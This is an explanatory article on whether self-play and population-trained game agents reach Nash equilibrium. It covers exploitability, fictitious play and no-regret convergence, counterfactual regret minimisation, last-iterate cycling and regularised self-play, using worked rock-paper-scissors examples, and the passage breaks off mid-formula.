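# Whether self-play and population training produce Nash play in trained agents

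## What it would mean for a trained agent to play Nash

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or past copies of itself. Population training extends this to a pool of programs that learn by playing one another, while some rule adds, drops or copies members. Programs trained in these ways play Go, chess, poker, StarCraft and Stratego at least as well as strong human players, and their makers often describe the result as a Nash equilibrium strategy. DeepMind even named its Stratego program DeepNash.

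The term "Nash" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who follows an exact Nash strategy and takes each side equally often does not lose on average to any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in full. Whether a trained program can be described this way depends on the game, the training method, and which of several objects the description refers to.

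### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of those strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is one of the three moves, while in chess it is a rule that fixes a move for every position that could arise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is the resulting average. The table gives the row player's payoff in rock-paper-scissors; the column player receives the negative.

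| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Scissors | -1 | 1 | 0 |

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no other strategy would earn that player more against them. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their pure strategies at random.

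In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every move has an average payoff of 0 against such an opponent, so neither player can gain by changing. This includes always playing rock, which is therefore a best response to the equilibrium strategy, though it is not an equilibrium strategy itself. So breaking even against the equilibrium strategy does not prove that a program plays it.

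### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game: one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. Suppose that player 1 had to announce x in advance (the probabilities, not the move that will come up). Player 2 would pick the most damaging reply, and the best player 1 could secure is max over x of min over y of u(x, y). If player 2 had to announce first, player 1 could secure min over y of max over x. Going second can only help. The surprising part, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Algorithmic Game Theory* lecture notes stress, is that going first does not hurt. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 as the minimax theorem:

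max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The number v is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0.

*Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) proves the guarantee in a couple of lines. Let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving y\*, and player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, so u(x\*, y) is at least u(x\*, y\*) for every y. This means x\* earns at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. The same reasoning for player 1 shows that y\* never lets player 1 earn more than that payoff, so the payoff must equal v. Conversely, any pair of strategies that each maximise their player's worst-case payoff forms an equilibrium.

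This also shows why the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium is unique. A mixture that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s loses on average to paper unless r is at most s, to rock unless s is at most p, and to scissors unless p is at most r. Only equal thirds meet all three conditions.

A Nash strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, but it generally won't win as much as possible against a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every game.

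When a zero-sum game has several equilibria, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. Suppose x₁ is the first player's strategy in one equilibrium and y₂ is the second player's strategy in another. Since x₁ secures at least v, the value of the game, against anything and y₂ concedes at most v to anything, the pair produces exactly v and neither player can improve on it. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, stone, that behaved exactly like rock. It would be an equilibrium for both players to mix rock, paper and scissors equally, or for both to mix stone, paper and scissors equally, and a player using the first mix against the second would be no worse off.

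For this reason it makes sense to call one agent's strategy "Nash" without mentioning the opponent's. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a Nash strategy as one that occurs in some equilibrium, and restricts the definition to two-player zero-sum games. In other games the property can fail. In one of Nash's examples, two players each gain 1 if they match and each lose 10 if they do not, so players using strategies from different equilibria can both lose 10.

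Learning isn't needed to find an equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that linear programming finds one in time polynomial in the size of the table. Self-play matters for games like poker and Stratego, whose tables are far too large to write down.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A trained strategy will almost never be an exact equilibrium, so the useful question is how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win from it. The usual measure is exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies as

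exploitability(x, y) = [max_x′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′)] / 2

The first term is player 1's payoff from a best response to y. The second is player 1's payoff from x when player 2 plays a best response. Their difference, the duality gap, equals the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Half the gap is what a worst-case opponent wins on average when it plays each side half the time. The gap is zero if and only if x and y form an equilibrium.

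Against an agent that always plays rock in both seats, paper wins 1 as player 1 and holds the agent to -1 as player 2. The gap is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each is less exploitable. Paper beats its rock and loses to its scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors averages -0.25, so paper is the best response. The gap is 0.5 and the exploitability is 0.25, which means the agent loses 25 points per hundred games on average to an opponent who always plays paper.

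Exploitability figures from different papers are not always directly comparable, because not all papers divide by two. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the name exploitability for the whole sum, so the same always-rock agent would score 2 under that definition. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the possible gain over all players, which matches the halved version when there are two players.

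Exploitability is also hard to measure in practice, because it requires a best response, and finding one means solving the whole game from the opponent's side. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), who introduced DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this computation intractable in Stratego. Exploitability is therefore well defined in the largest games, but nobody knows its value.

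### How training changes a policy, and against whom

A modern game-playing agent stores its strategy in a policy network, a neural network that takes in what the player can observe and outputs a probability for each available action. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. DeepNash's network takes in an encoding of its own pieces, the public information about both sides and the last 40 moves. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors the player has nothing to observe, so the network could be just three scores that a formula turns into three probabilities.

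In reinforcement learning, the program plays games, records its actions and their results, and adjusts the weights so that actions with better results than the current average become more likely and actions with worse results less likely. Suppose the network plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 50/25/25 against a copy of itself. Over many games, the average payoff is 0.25 for paper, 0 for rock and -0.25 for scissors. A standard policy-gradient step moves the scores in the direction that raises average payoff fastest. With step size 1, it changes the mixture to about 50/27/23.

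The new mixture beats the old one by a little under 0.01 points a game, but it is also easier to exploit. An opponent who always plays paper now wins about 0.26 points a game against it, up from 0.25. The update is designed to improve the agent against the opponent it just faced, and it doesn't account for a worst-case opponent. Because the agent trains against a copy of itself that also changes, the mixture can keep circling the equilibrium instead of settling there.

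The choice of opponents therefore matters a great deal. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual options. The simplest is to play only the latest copy of the learner. Others sample uniformly from all past copies, sample from a recent window of them, or choose more often the copies that the learner has trouble beating. In population training, each learner draws its opponents from a probability distribution over the policies in the pool, called a meta-strategy. The designers may fix this distribution in advance or recompute it from the results of games between members.

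AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, was trained in a population of this kind. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the developers repeatedly branched new competitors off existing ones, froze the originals as opponents, and gave each agent its own objective, such as beating one particular rival. In October of that year, DeepMind (2019) described adding agents whose sole purpose was to expose the main agent's weaknesses. These agents partly substitute for the worst-case opponent that ordinary self-play lacks, but how well they do so depends on their training.

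### Four things that may "play Nash"

A single training project can produce several strategies that might be called Nash: the time-average of the strategies played during training, the last iterate, a mixture over a population, and the network that the developers release. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be at equilibrium while another is far from it.

The time-average strategy is the mixture of all the strategies the agent held during training. It can be played by drawing a saved copy at random at the start of each game and using that copy until the end. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors cycles through always rock, always paper and always scissors, spending equal time on each. Its exploitability is 1 at every moment, yet its time-average is the equilibrium mixture, which has exploitability 0. Many classical convergence proofs concern this average. But *Efficient Last-Iterate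 Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) points to the computation and memory needed to produce and store it, and to the lingering influence of poor early strategies.

The last iterate is the strategy in place when training stops, which is what most people think of as the trained agent. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes the duality gap of the average strategy, the gap of the last iterate, and the smallest gap at any step. The smallest gap is of little help unless someone can compute exploitability to identify which saved copy achieved it.

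*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) reports that, in simulated takeover auctions, the last iterate of a policy-gradient run had an exploitability of 0.052, against 0.021 for an average of the network's action probabilities over the later part of training. Averaging the network's weights instead, a shortcut that takes less computation in games too large to tabulate, gave 0.026. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so theorems about average strategies don't cover the weight-averaged network. It did well here, but the experiment covered only one game and three runs, and the last iterate's exploitability varied a good deal between runs (plus or minus 0.026).

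With a population, "Nash" often refers to a mixture over its members. DeepMind drew the AlphaStar agents that faced professional players from what it called the Nash distribution of the league, "the least exploitable set of complementary competitors". Such a mixture is an equilibrium of a smaller game, in which each player only chooses which member to send out. It is safe against every member of the population, but possibly against no other opponent. If the pool contains only always-rock and always-paper, its equilibrium is to send out always-paper, which loses every game to scissors. The equilibrium carries over to the full game only if, for every strategy outside the pool, one of its members or a mixture of them is an answer.

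The equilibrium guarantee assumes independent draws from the mixture, but DeepMind drew the agents without replacement. With a pool of just rock, paper and scissors, an opponent who had seen the first two would know the third. With a league of hundreds of agents, an opponent could infer far less from earlier draws, but still something.

Finally, the network that people play against may differ from the one that training produced. Perolat and colleagues state that DeepNash's learning algorithm converges to an approximate equilibrium. Before release, they also fine-tuned the network by thresholding and rounding its action probabilities, and during play a further step filtered out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Such a step can make a strategy much easier to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, removing every move with a probability below 30 percent from the 50/25/25 mixture leaves only rock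 and raises exploitability from 0.25 to 1. DeepNash's filter targeted moves of very low probability, many of them blunders, and may well have made the program harder to beat. Nobody can check this by computing a best response in Stratego. The researchers instead report the finished program's record against other programs and human players, which is direct evidence about that program but covers only the opponents it played.

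## Proofs that average play approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games

The classical proofs about average play begin with fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951 to compute equilibria by simulating play. In each round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the players' move frequencies converge to the set of equilibria.

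### Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors

The table follows a run that Wang (2025) works out exactly in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. Each move's score is the total it would have earned against the opponent's moves so far. Each player next chooses the move with the highest score, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Because the game is symmetric and both players follow the same rule, they make the same choice in every round.

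| Round | Both play | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Scores of rock / paper / scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / -1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | -1 / 1 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | -2 / 1 / 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 1 / 3 / 0 | -3 / 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1 / 3 / 1 | -2 / 0 / 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 / 3 / 2 | -1 / -1 / 2 | 0.33 |
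| 7 | Scissors | 1 / 3 / 3 | 0 / -2 / 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 / 3 / 4 | 1 / -3 / 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 / 3 / 5 | 2 / -4 / 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 / 3 / 5 | 2 / -3 / 1 | 0.20 |
| 11 | Rock | 3 / 3 / 5 | 2 / -2 / 0 | 0.18 |
| 12 | Rock | 4 / 3 / 5 | 2 / -1 / -1 | 0.17 |

The runs of identical choices get longer: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Their average play has an exploitability of about 0.02, but both then play rock 61 times in a row. Average play approaches equal thirds, even though the choice in every single round has an exploitability of 1.

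In this game the exploitability of average play falls roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's proof guarantees only much slower convergence than this. If one player has m moves and the other n, it bounds the duality gap by a constant times t^(-1/(m+n-2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is -1/18, so halving the bound takes 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks in every game at least as fast as t^(-1/2), which is the rate in rock-paper-scissors.

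Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted one version of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player names one of n options, and player 1 wins a point if the two match. If an adversary breaks every tie between best responses in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as t^(-1/n). If a fixed order of preference breaks the ties instead, the gap in the same game shrinks as t^(-1/2), so the result left open whether the conjecture holds for ordinary tie-breaking.

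Wang's ten-move game ruled that out, because it has no ties after the first round and its gap shrinks as t^(-1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a long stretch and then moves to the next. Each stretch undoes the progress of the others. The first t rounds contain about t^(1/3) stretches of about t^(2/3) rounds each. Each stretch raises the highest score by about the square root of its length, t^(1/3), so the highest score reaches about t^(2/3). Dividing by t gives a gap of about t^(-1/3).

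Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the idea to a family of games. One with 20 moves has a gap that shrinks as t^(-1/4). Another, with 76 moves, has a rate of t^(-1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. For any c > 0, however small, some game in the family converges more slowly than t^(-c). They also checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But mathematicians built these games to converge slowly, and Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

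Even the average does not always settle on one strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs games in which the average approaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving within it. This matters little in a zero-sum game, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum expected payoff.

In large games, the computation each round requires matters more than any of the points above. Rudolph and colleagues point out that computing a best response in such a game takes an entire reinforcement learning run, so even a few hundred rounds can be infeasible. Double oracle, a related method covered in a later section, also requires repeated best responses.

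### From low regret to equilibrium

Fictitious play is also predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knew the rule could win every round by playing the move that beats its next one. The usual measure of this failure is regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy throughout. Against any sequence of opposing moves, the total payoffs of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors sum to zero, so at least one of them has a total of at least zero. A player who lost every round therefore has an average regret of at least 1 per round.

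A no-regret learner is a procedure whose average regret goes to zero against every opponent, including one that knows the procedure. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that when two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. The theorem is usually dated to their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), but their *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) had already used the main steps to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem.

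Suppose the players complete T rounds, using the strategies x_t and y_t in round t. Let x̄ and ȳ be their time-average strategies, and let ū be player 1's average payoff over the T rounds. A fixed strategy x′ would have earned player 1 an average of u(x′, ȳ), because a payoff against a mixture is the average of the payoffs against its parts. If player 1's average regret is at most e₁, then

max_x′ u(x′, ȳ) − ū ≤ e₁

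Player 2 wants u to be low and paid out ū on average. A fixed strategy y′ would have cost player 2 an average of u(x̄, y′). If player 2's average regret is at most e₂, then

ū − min_y′ u(x̄, y′) ≤ e₂

Adding the two lines removes ū:

max_x′ u(x′, ȳ) − min_y′ u(x̄, y′) ≤ e₁ + e₂

The left side is the duality gap of x̄ and ȳ, so the pair of averages is close to equilibrium whenever both regrets are small. Therefore x̄ also earns at least v − e₁ − e₂ against any opponent, where v is the value of the game.

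The first dozen rounds of fictitious play illustrate the sum. Every round was a tie, so ū is 0. Always playing rock would have earned 2 points over the 12 rounds, so each player's average regret is 2/12. The two regrets add up to 1/3, half of which is the 0.17 in the last row of the table. The match is exact because the gap of the averages equals the sum of the average regrets, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) state in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

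The proof works even if the two learners use different procedures and the strategies x_t never converge. The game must be zero-sum, however, because ū cancels only if player 1's winnings are player 2's losses. In other games, average play reaches only a weaker kind of equilibrium, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) notes.

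### How many rounds a guarantee takes

The best-known no-regret learner is multiplicative weights. Every move starts with the same weight, and the player chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that move would have earned against the opponent's strategy and η is a small step size. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes this as a soft version of fictitious play. The player gives higher probability to moves with better records instead of always playing the one with the best record.

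With N moves, payoffs between -1 and 1, and a suitable step size, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(2 ln N / T), a bound that appears in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019). In rock-paper-scissors, N is 3 and 2 ln N is about 2.2, so after 22,000 rounds each player's average regret is at most √(2.2 / 22,000), or 0.01. The duality gap of the averages is then at most 0.02 and their exploitability at most 0.01. The required step size is also about 0.01, so a winning move gains about 1 percent in weight.

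The multiplicative-weights guarantee depends only on the number of moves and the range of payoffs, so the same bound of about 22,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.02 holds for every three-move game with payoffs between -1 and 1. Play in a particular game can converge much faster. In rock-paper-scissors, two multiplicative-weights learners with equal starting weights are at the equilibrium from the first round, and their weights never change because every move earns 0. Fictitious play takes about 4,500 rounds to bring the gap to 0.02 in the same game. The constants in Freund and Schapire's 1996 analysis would raise the multiplicative-weights guarantee to about 88,000 rounds.

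Multiplicative weights has an advantage over fictitious play in larger games. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a game with a million moves per player needs about 276,000 rounds for the same guarantee, less than 13 times as many as a game with three. Making the gap ten times smaller, however, takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cai and colleagues describe a variant that counts the most recent payoffs twice. When both players use it, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so a gap ten times smaller takes only ten times as many rounds. According to *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, no method that averages all rounds equally can have a better worst-case rate.

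### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a game with a sequence of decisions, the number of pure strategies grows much faster than the number of decisions. A player with 20 decision points and three options at each has about 3.5 billion complete plans, and basic multiplicative weights needs a weight for every one. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues avoided this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which needs only one entry for each option at each decision point.

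A decision point here is an information set, meaning all the game states that the player cannot tell apart. In poker, two states with the same betting and the same cards visible to the player belong to one information set, whatever the opponent holds. CFR splits the probability of reaching an information set into two factors, one from the player's own choices and one from the opponent's choices and chance, such as the deal.

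The counterfactual regret of an option compares what the player would earn by always taking that option at the information set with what the current strategy earns from there on. CFR multiplies the difference by the probability that the game would reach that point if the player tried to get there, which depends only on the opponent and chance.

A two-step version of rock-paper-scissors can show why. One player first decides between rock and "not rock", and after "not rock" chooses paper or scissors. The opponent learns nothing until the end. Suppose both players currently use the 50/25/25 mixture from the previous section, against which paper earns 0.25, rock 0 and scissors -0.25.

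- At the first decision, rock earns 0. "Not rock", followed by an even split of paper and scissors, also earns 0. There is no regret.
- At the second decision, always choosing paper would raise the payoff from 0 to 0.25. The regret for paper is 0.25.

The local regrets add up to 0.25, which equals the regret for the whole game, since always playing paper would have earned 0.25 instead of 0. If CFR also multiplied the second regret by the player's own one-half probability of reaching that decision, the total would be 0.125. This would understate what the player could gain, because a better strategy would reach the second decision every time.

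The same accounting works in any game where players remember what they have seen and done. When a player switches to an alternative strategy at one decision point and all later ones, the total gain is the gain from changing that one choice and then playing as before, plus the gain available at the later decision points that the new choice leads to. Splitting those later gains in the same way, down to the last decision, turns the whole gain into a sum of local gains, each no larger than the local regret. So, as Zinkevich and colleagues state in their main theorem, the average regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive local regrets.

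The sum of the local regrets can be larger than the regret for the whole game. If the opponent had always played scissors, the local regrets in the example would be 0.75 for rock at the first decision and 0.5 for scissors at the second, 1.25 in total. The regret for the whole game would be only 0.75, because a player who always chooses rock never reaches the second decision.

CFR keeps the local regrets low with a rule called regret matching. At each information set, the player chooses options in proportion to their positive accumulated regrets, or uniformly if no option has positive regret. Each local average regret then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, whatever the opponent does. The average regret for the whole game shrinks too, so the proof about average play applies.

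Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. To make the game manageable, they sorted card sequences into ten groups per betting round, which cut it from about 9 × 10^17 states to 1.65 × 10^12, with 57 million information sets. After 2 billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, the average strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the reduced game, compared with a loss of 750 thousandths per hand for a player who always folds.

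The general theorem's bound on average regret grows with the number of information sets. At this size, the bound is hundreds of times larger than the whole range of payoffs, so the theorem alone could not have predicted this result. The researchers report a tighter bound for poker, but the direct evidence that the run came close to equilibrium is its measured exploitability. That measurement covers only opponents who group cards the same way the program does. In the full game, an opponent who distinguishes hands that the program treats as identical may win more.

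### Averaging when a game has several moves

A program can play the time-average mixture by drawing one of its saved strategies for each game. If it instead stores a single set of probabilities for each decision point, those probabilities must reproduce the mixture's behaviour, and a plain average of the saved strategies' probabilities does not.

Take the two-step version of rock-paper-scissors again, and suppose training produced two strategies.

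| | Rock at the first decision | Paper at the second decision | Resulting mix of rock / paper / scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Draw A or B at the start | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Plain average at each decision | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 |

Drawing A or B with equal probability gives the equilibrium. Averaging their probabilities separately at each decision gives too much paper, because strategy A always plays paper at the second decision but reaches it in only a third of games. Strategy B reaches it in every game, so its choice there should count three times as much. An opponent who always plays scissors wins 1/9 of a point per game against the incorrect average.

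Zinkevich and colleagues therefore weight each strategy's probabilities at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching it under that strategy. Here the weights are 1/3 for A and 1 for B, so the probability of paper is (1/3 × 1 + 1 × 1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/2, the correct value. CFR uses the opponent's and chance's reach probabilities to weight regrets and the player's own to weight the average strategy. The theorem does not cover an implementation that swaps them.

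### Where neural training departs from the proofs

These results assume that the learner knows what every option would have earned, or has an estimate that is right on average. Sampling can meet this condition. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled one deal of the cards per iteration, and according to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus computed their main strategies with sampled versions of CFR. But a learner that sees only the result of the move it played must divide that result by the move's probability to keep the estimate unbiased. If a move has a 1 percent probability, a win worth 1 then counts as 100, and the move counts as 0 in every round where it isn't played. Rudolph and colleagues identify this variance as a reason networks learn poorly from sampled CFR.

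Many neural methods reduce the variance by using a second network to estimate payoffs, but those estimates can be biased. If every estimate is within δ of the true payoff, where δ is unknown in large games, a player's true average regret can exceed the estimated one by up to 2δ, and the bound on the duality gap grows by up to 4δ. With errors of up to 0.05 per payoff, the proof no longer guarantees a gap below 0.2, however long training lasts.

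The proof for CFR also assumes a separate entry for every action at every information set, so that changing one entry does not affect the others. A neural network shares weights across positions, so an update that lowers regret in one position can raise it in another, and the network's behaviour in positions that training never reached depends on how it generalises. The requirement that players remember everything can fail too. For example, the move history given to DeepNash's network covers only the last 40 moves.

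The proof assumes that both players update at once, but many of the fastest table-based solvers update one player at a time. The two regrets then refer to slightly different pairs of strategies, so ū does not cancel exactly. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* proves convergence for some of these alternating methods but notes that one of the strongest still has no general guarantee. That method is the solver in Obscuro, a program that plays a version of chess with hidden pieces better than people do.

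Finally, the training procedure has to keep track of the average strategy. A table-based solver does this with a second table of running totals. A neural training run could save its past networks and sample one for each game, or train another network to imitate the average, which a later section examines. Most self-play runs do neither and keep the latest network, whose exploitability the theorem does not bound.

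## Why the final strategy can cycle, and the methods that make it converge

The latest strategy can move away from equilibrium while the average approaches it. This can happen in a game where player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 1 pays player 2 the product xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Matching pennies, in which player 2 wins if two coins show the same side and player 1 wins if they differ, has the same payoff if x and y are the players' probabilities of heads, rescaled so that 0 means one half and 1 means always heads.

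Suppose that in each round both players take a small step in the direction that improves their own result against the other's current number. With step size η, the updates are

x_{t+1} = x_t − η y_t
y_{t+1} = y_t + η x_t

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η², because the cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and is about 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and starting from a distance of 1 they end the first turn at about 1.37. Their average position over that turn is only about 0.06 from equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by only about 3 percent per turn, but play still moves outwards.

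With infinitely small steps, the path is a closed circle. Kim and Bailey (2025), in *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, compare this case to a weight on a frictionless spring, where x is the position, y is the momentum, and the energy stays constant. They also study players who take turns, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new number. In the xy game with η = 0.1, turn-taking keeps x² − 0.1xy + y² constant, so play no longer diverges, but it doesn't converge either, and its distance from the equilibrium stays within 3 percent of the starting value.

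### Cycling in general zero-sum games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that cycling is the normal behaviour of a large family of learning rules known as follow the regularised leader. Each player tracks what every move would have earned so far and plays the mixture that maximises the total score minus a penalty for concentrating on a few moves. Different penalties give multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, and the players learn in infinitely small steps, then from almost every starting point their strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

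The proof follows a set of possible starting points, described by the differences between the moves' scores. A player's payoffs for each move depend only on the opponent's strategy, so the set keeps the same volume as play goes on and can't shrink to a point. A quantity that acts like the distance to equilibrium also stays constant, which keeps every path within a bounded region. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that almost every path in such a system returns close to its start.

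Each player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t even while play cycles, so low regret doesn't show that the players have settled. If no equilibrium uses every move, the players first abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that play converges to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Play still cycles if the two players use different penalties.

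With steps of ordinary size, play moves outwards, as in the xy game. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) restate their 2018 result that multiplicative weights and the other algorithms in its family move away from an equilibrium that uses every move. In two-move games, the probability of some move comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

A short calculation shows why multiplicative weights behaves this way. Measure a player's distance from an equilibrium strategy x\* by the relative entropy, D = Σ x\*(a) ln(x\*(a) / x(a)), summed over the moves a. One round of multiplicative weights multiplies x(a) by e^(ηg(a)), where g(a) is what move a would have earned, and then divides by a number Z that makes the probabilities sum to 1. So D changes by

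ln Z − η Σ x\*(a) g(a)

The equilibrium uses every move, so each equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against any opponent, and the two second terms cancel when the changes for both players are added. Z is the average of e^(ηg(a)) under the player's current mixture. Because the exponential function is convex, ln Z is at least η times the player's average payoff in that round. The two players' payoffs also cancel, so the total distance never falls. It rises unless both players are indifferent between all their moves, which happens only at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners therefore move away from equilibrium unless they start there.

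The average strategy can converge even when the final strategy cycles. Bailey and Piliouras study gradient ascent with a fixed step size in games with two moves per player. Each turn around the equilibrium increases the distance from it, measured in accumulated payoffs, by a constant amount and takes time proportional to that distance, so T rounds contain about √T turns. Total regret grows only as √T, and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. Yet after a finite number of rounds, at least one player is always using a pure strategy.

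### Looking ahead

In the xy game, each gradient step is a straight line along the tangent to the circle, so it always ends outside the circle. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects the direction with a trial step. The players work out where an ordinary step would take them, compute the payoffs there, and then apply those payoffs from their original position. In the xy game the actual updates become

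x_{t+1} = x_t − η y_t − η² x_t
y_{t+1} = y_t + η x_t − η² y_t

The last term in each line pulls straight towards the equilibrium, although neither player knows where it is. With η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks to about 61% of its original value in 100 steps. The step size must stay below 1, because larger steps overshoot and play diverges again.

Extragradient needs two payoff calculations per update. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it predicts the opponent's next position from the last two. Player 1 responds to 2y_t − y_{t−1}, which is where y will be if it keeps moving at the same rate. In the xy game, this method also brings the distance from equilibrium to about 0.61 after 100 steps.

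According to Cai and colleagues, the duality gap of the last iterate shrinks as 1/√T under both methods, and examples show that neither can do better in the worst case. Adding a pull towards the starting point that gradually weakens improves the rate to 1/T, the best possible for any method that uses only gradients.

In optimistic multiplicative weights, the variant that counts the most recent payoffs twice, the last iterate converges much more slowly than the average. It does converge, and in a game with one equilibrium its error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. But that factor depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game of a given size.

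Fasoulakis and colleagues study a variant with a very large trial step, close to a best response, followed by a small real one. They prove its duality gap also shrinks geometrically at a rate that depends on the game, and in their experiments it matches or beats the optimistic gradient method. They prove it is not a no-regret learner, so it has no regret guarantee against arbitrary opponents during training. This is acceptable in self-play, where both sides follow the same rule.

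### Pulling play towards a reference

Regularised self-play changes the game so that ordinary learning converges. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, also called a magnet. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, add this penalty to the reward. Let player 1 use strategy x with reference ρ₁, let player 2 use y with reference ρ₂, and let α be the strength of the pull. If player 1 chooses move a and player 2 chooses b, player 1 receives

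r(a, b) − α ln(x(a) / ρ₁(a)) + α ln(y(b) / ρ₂(b))

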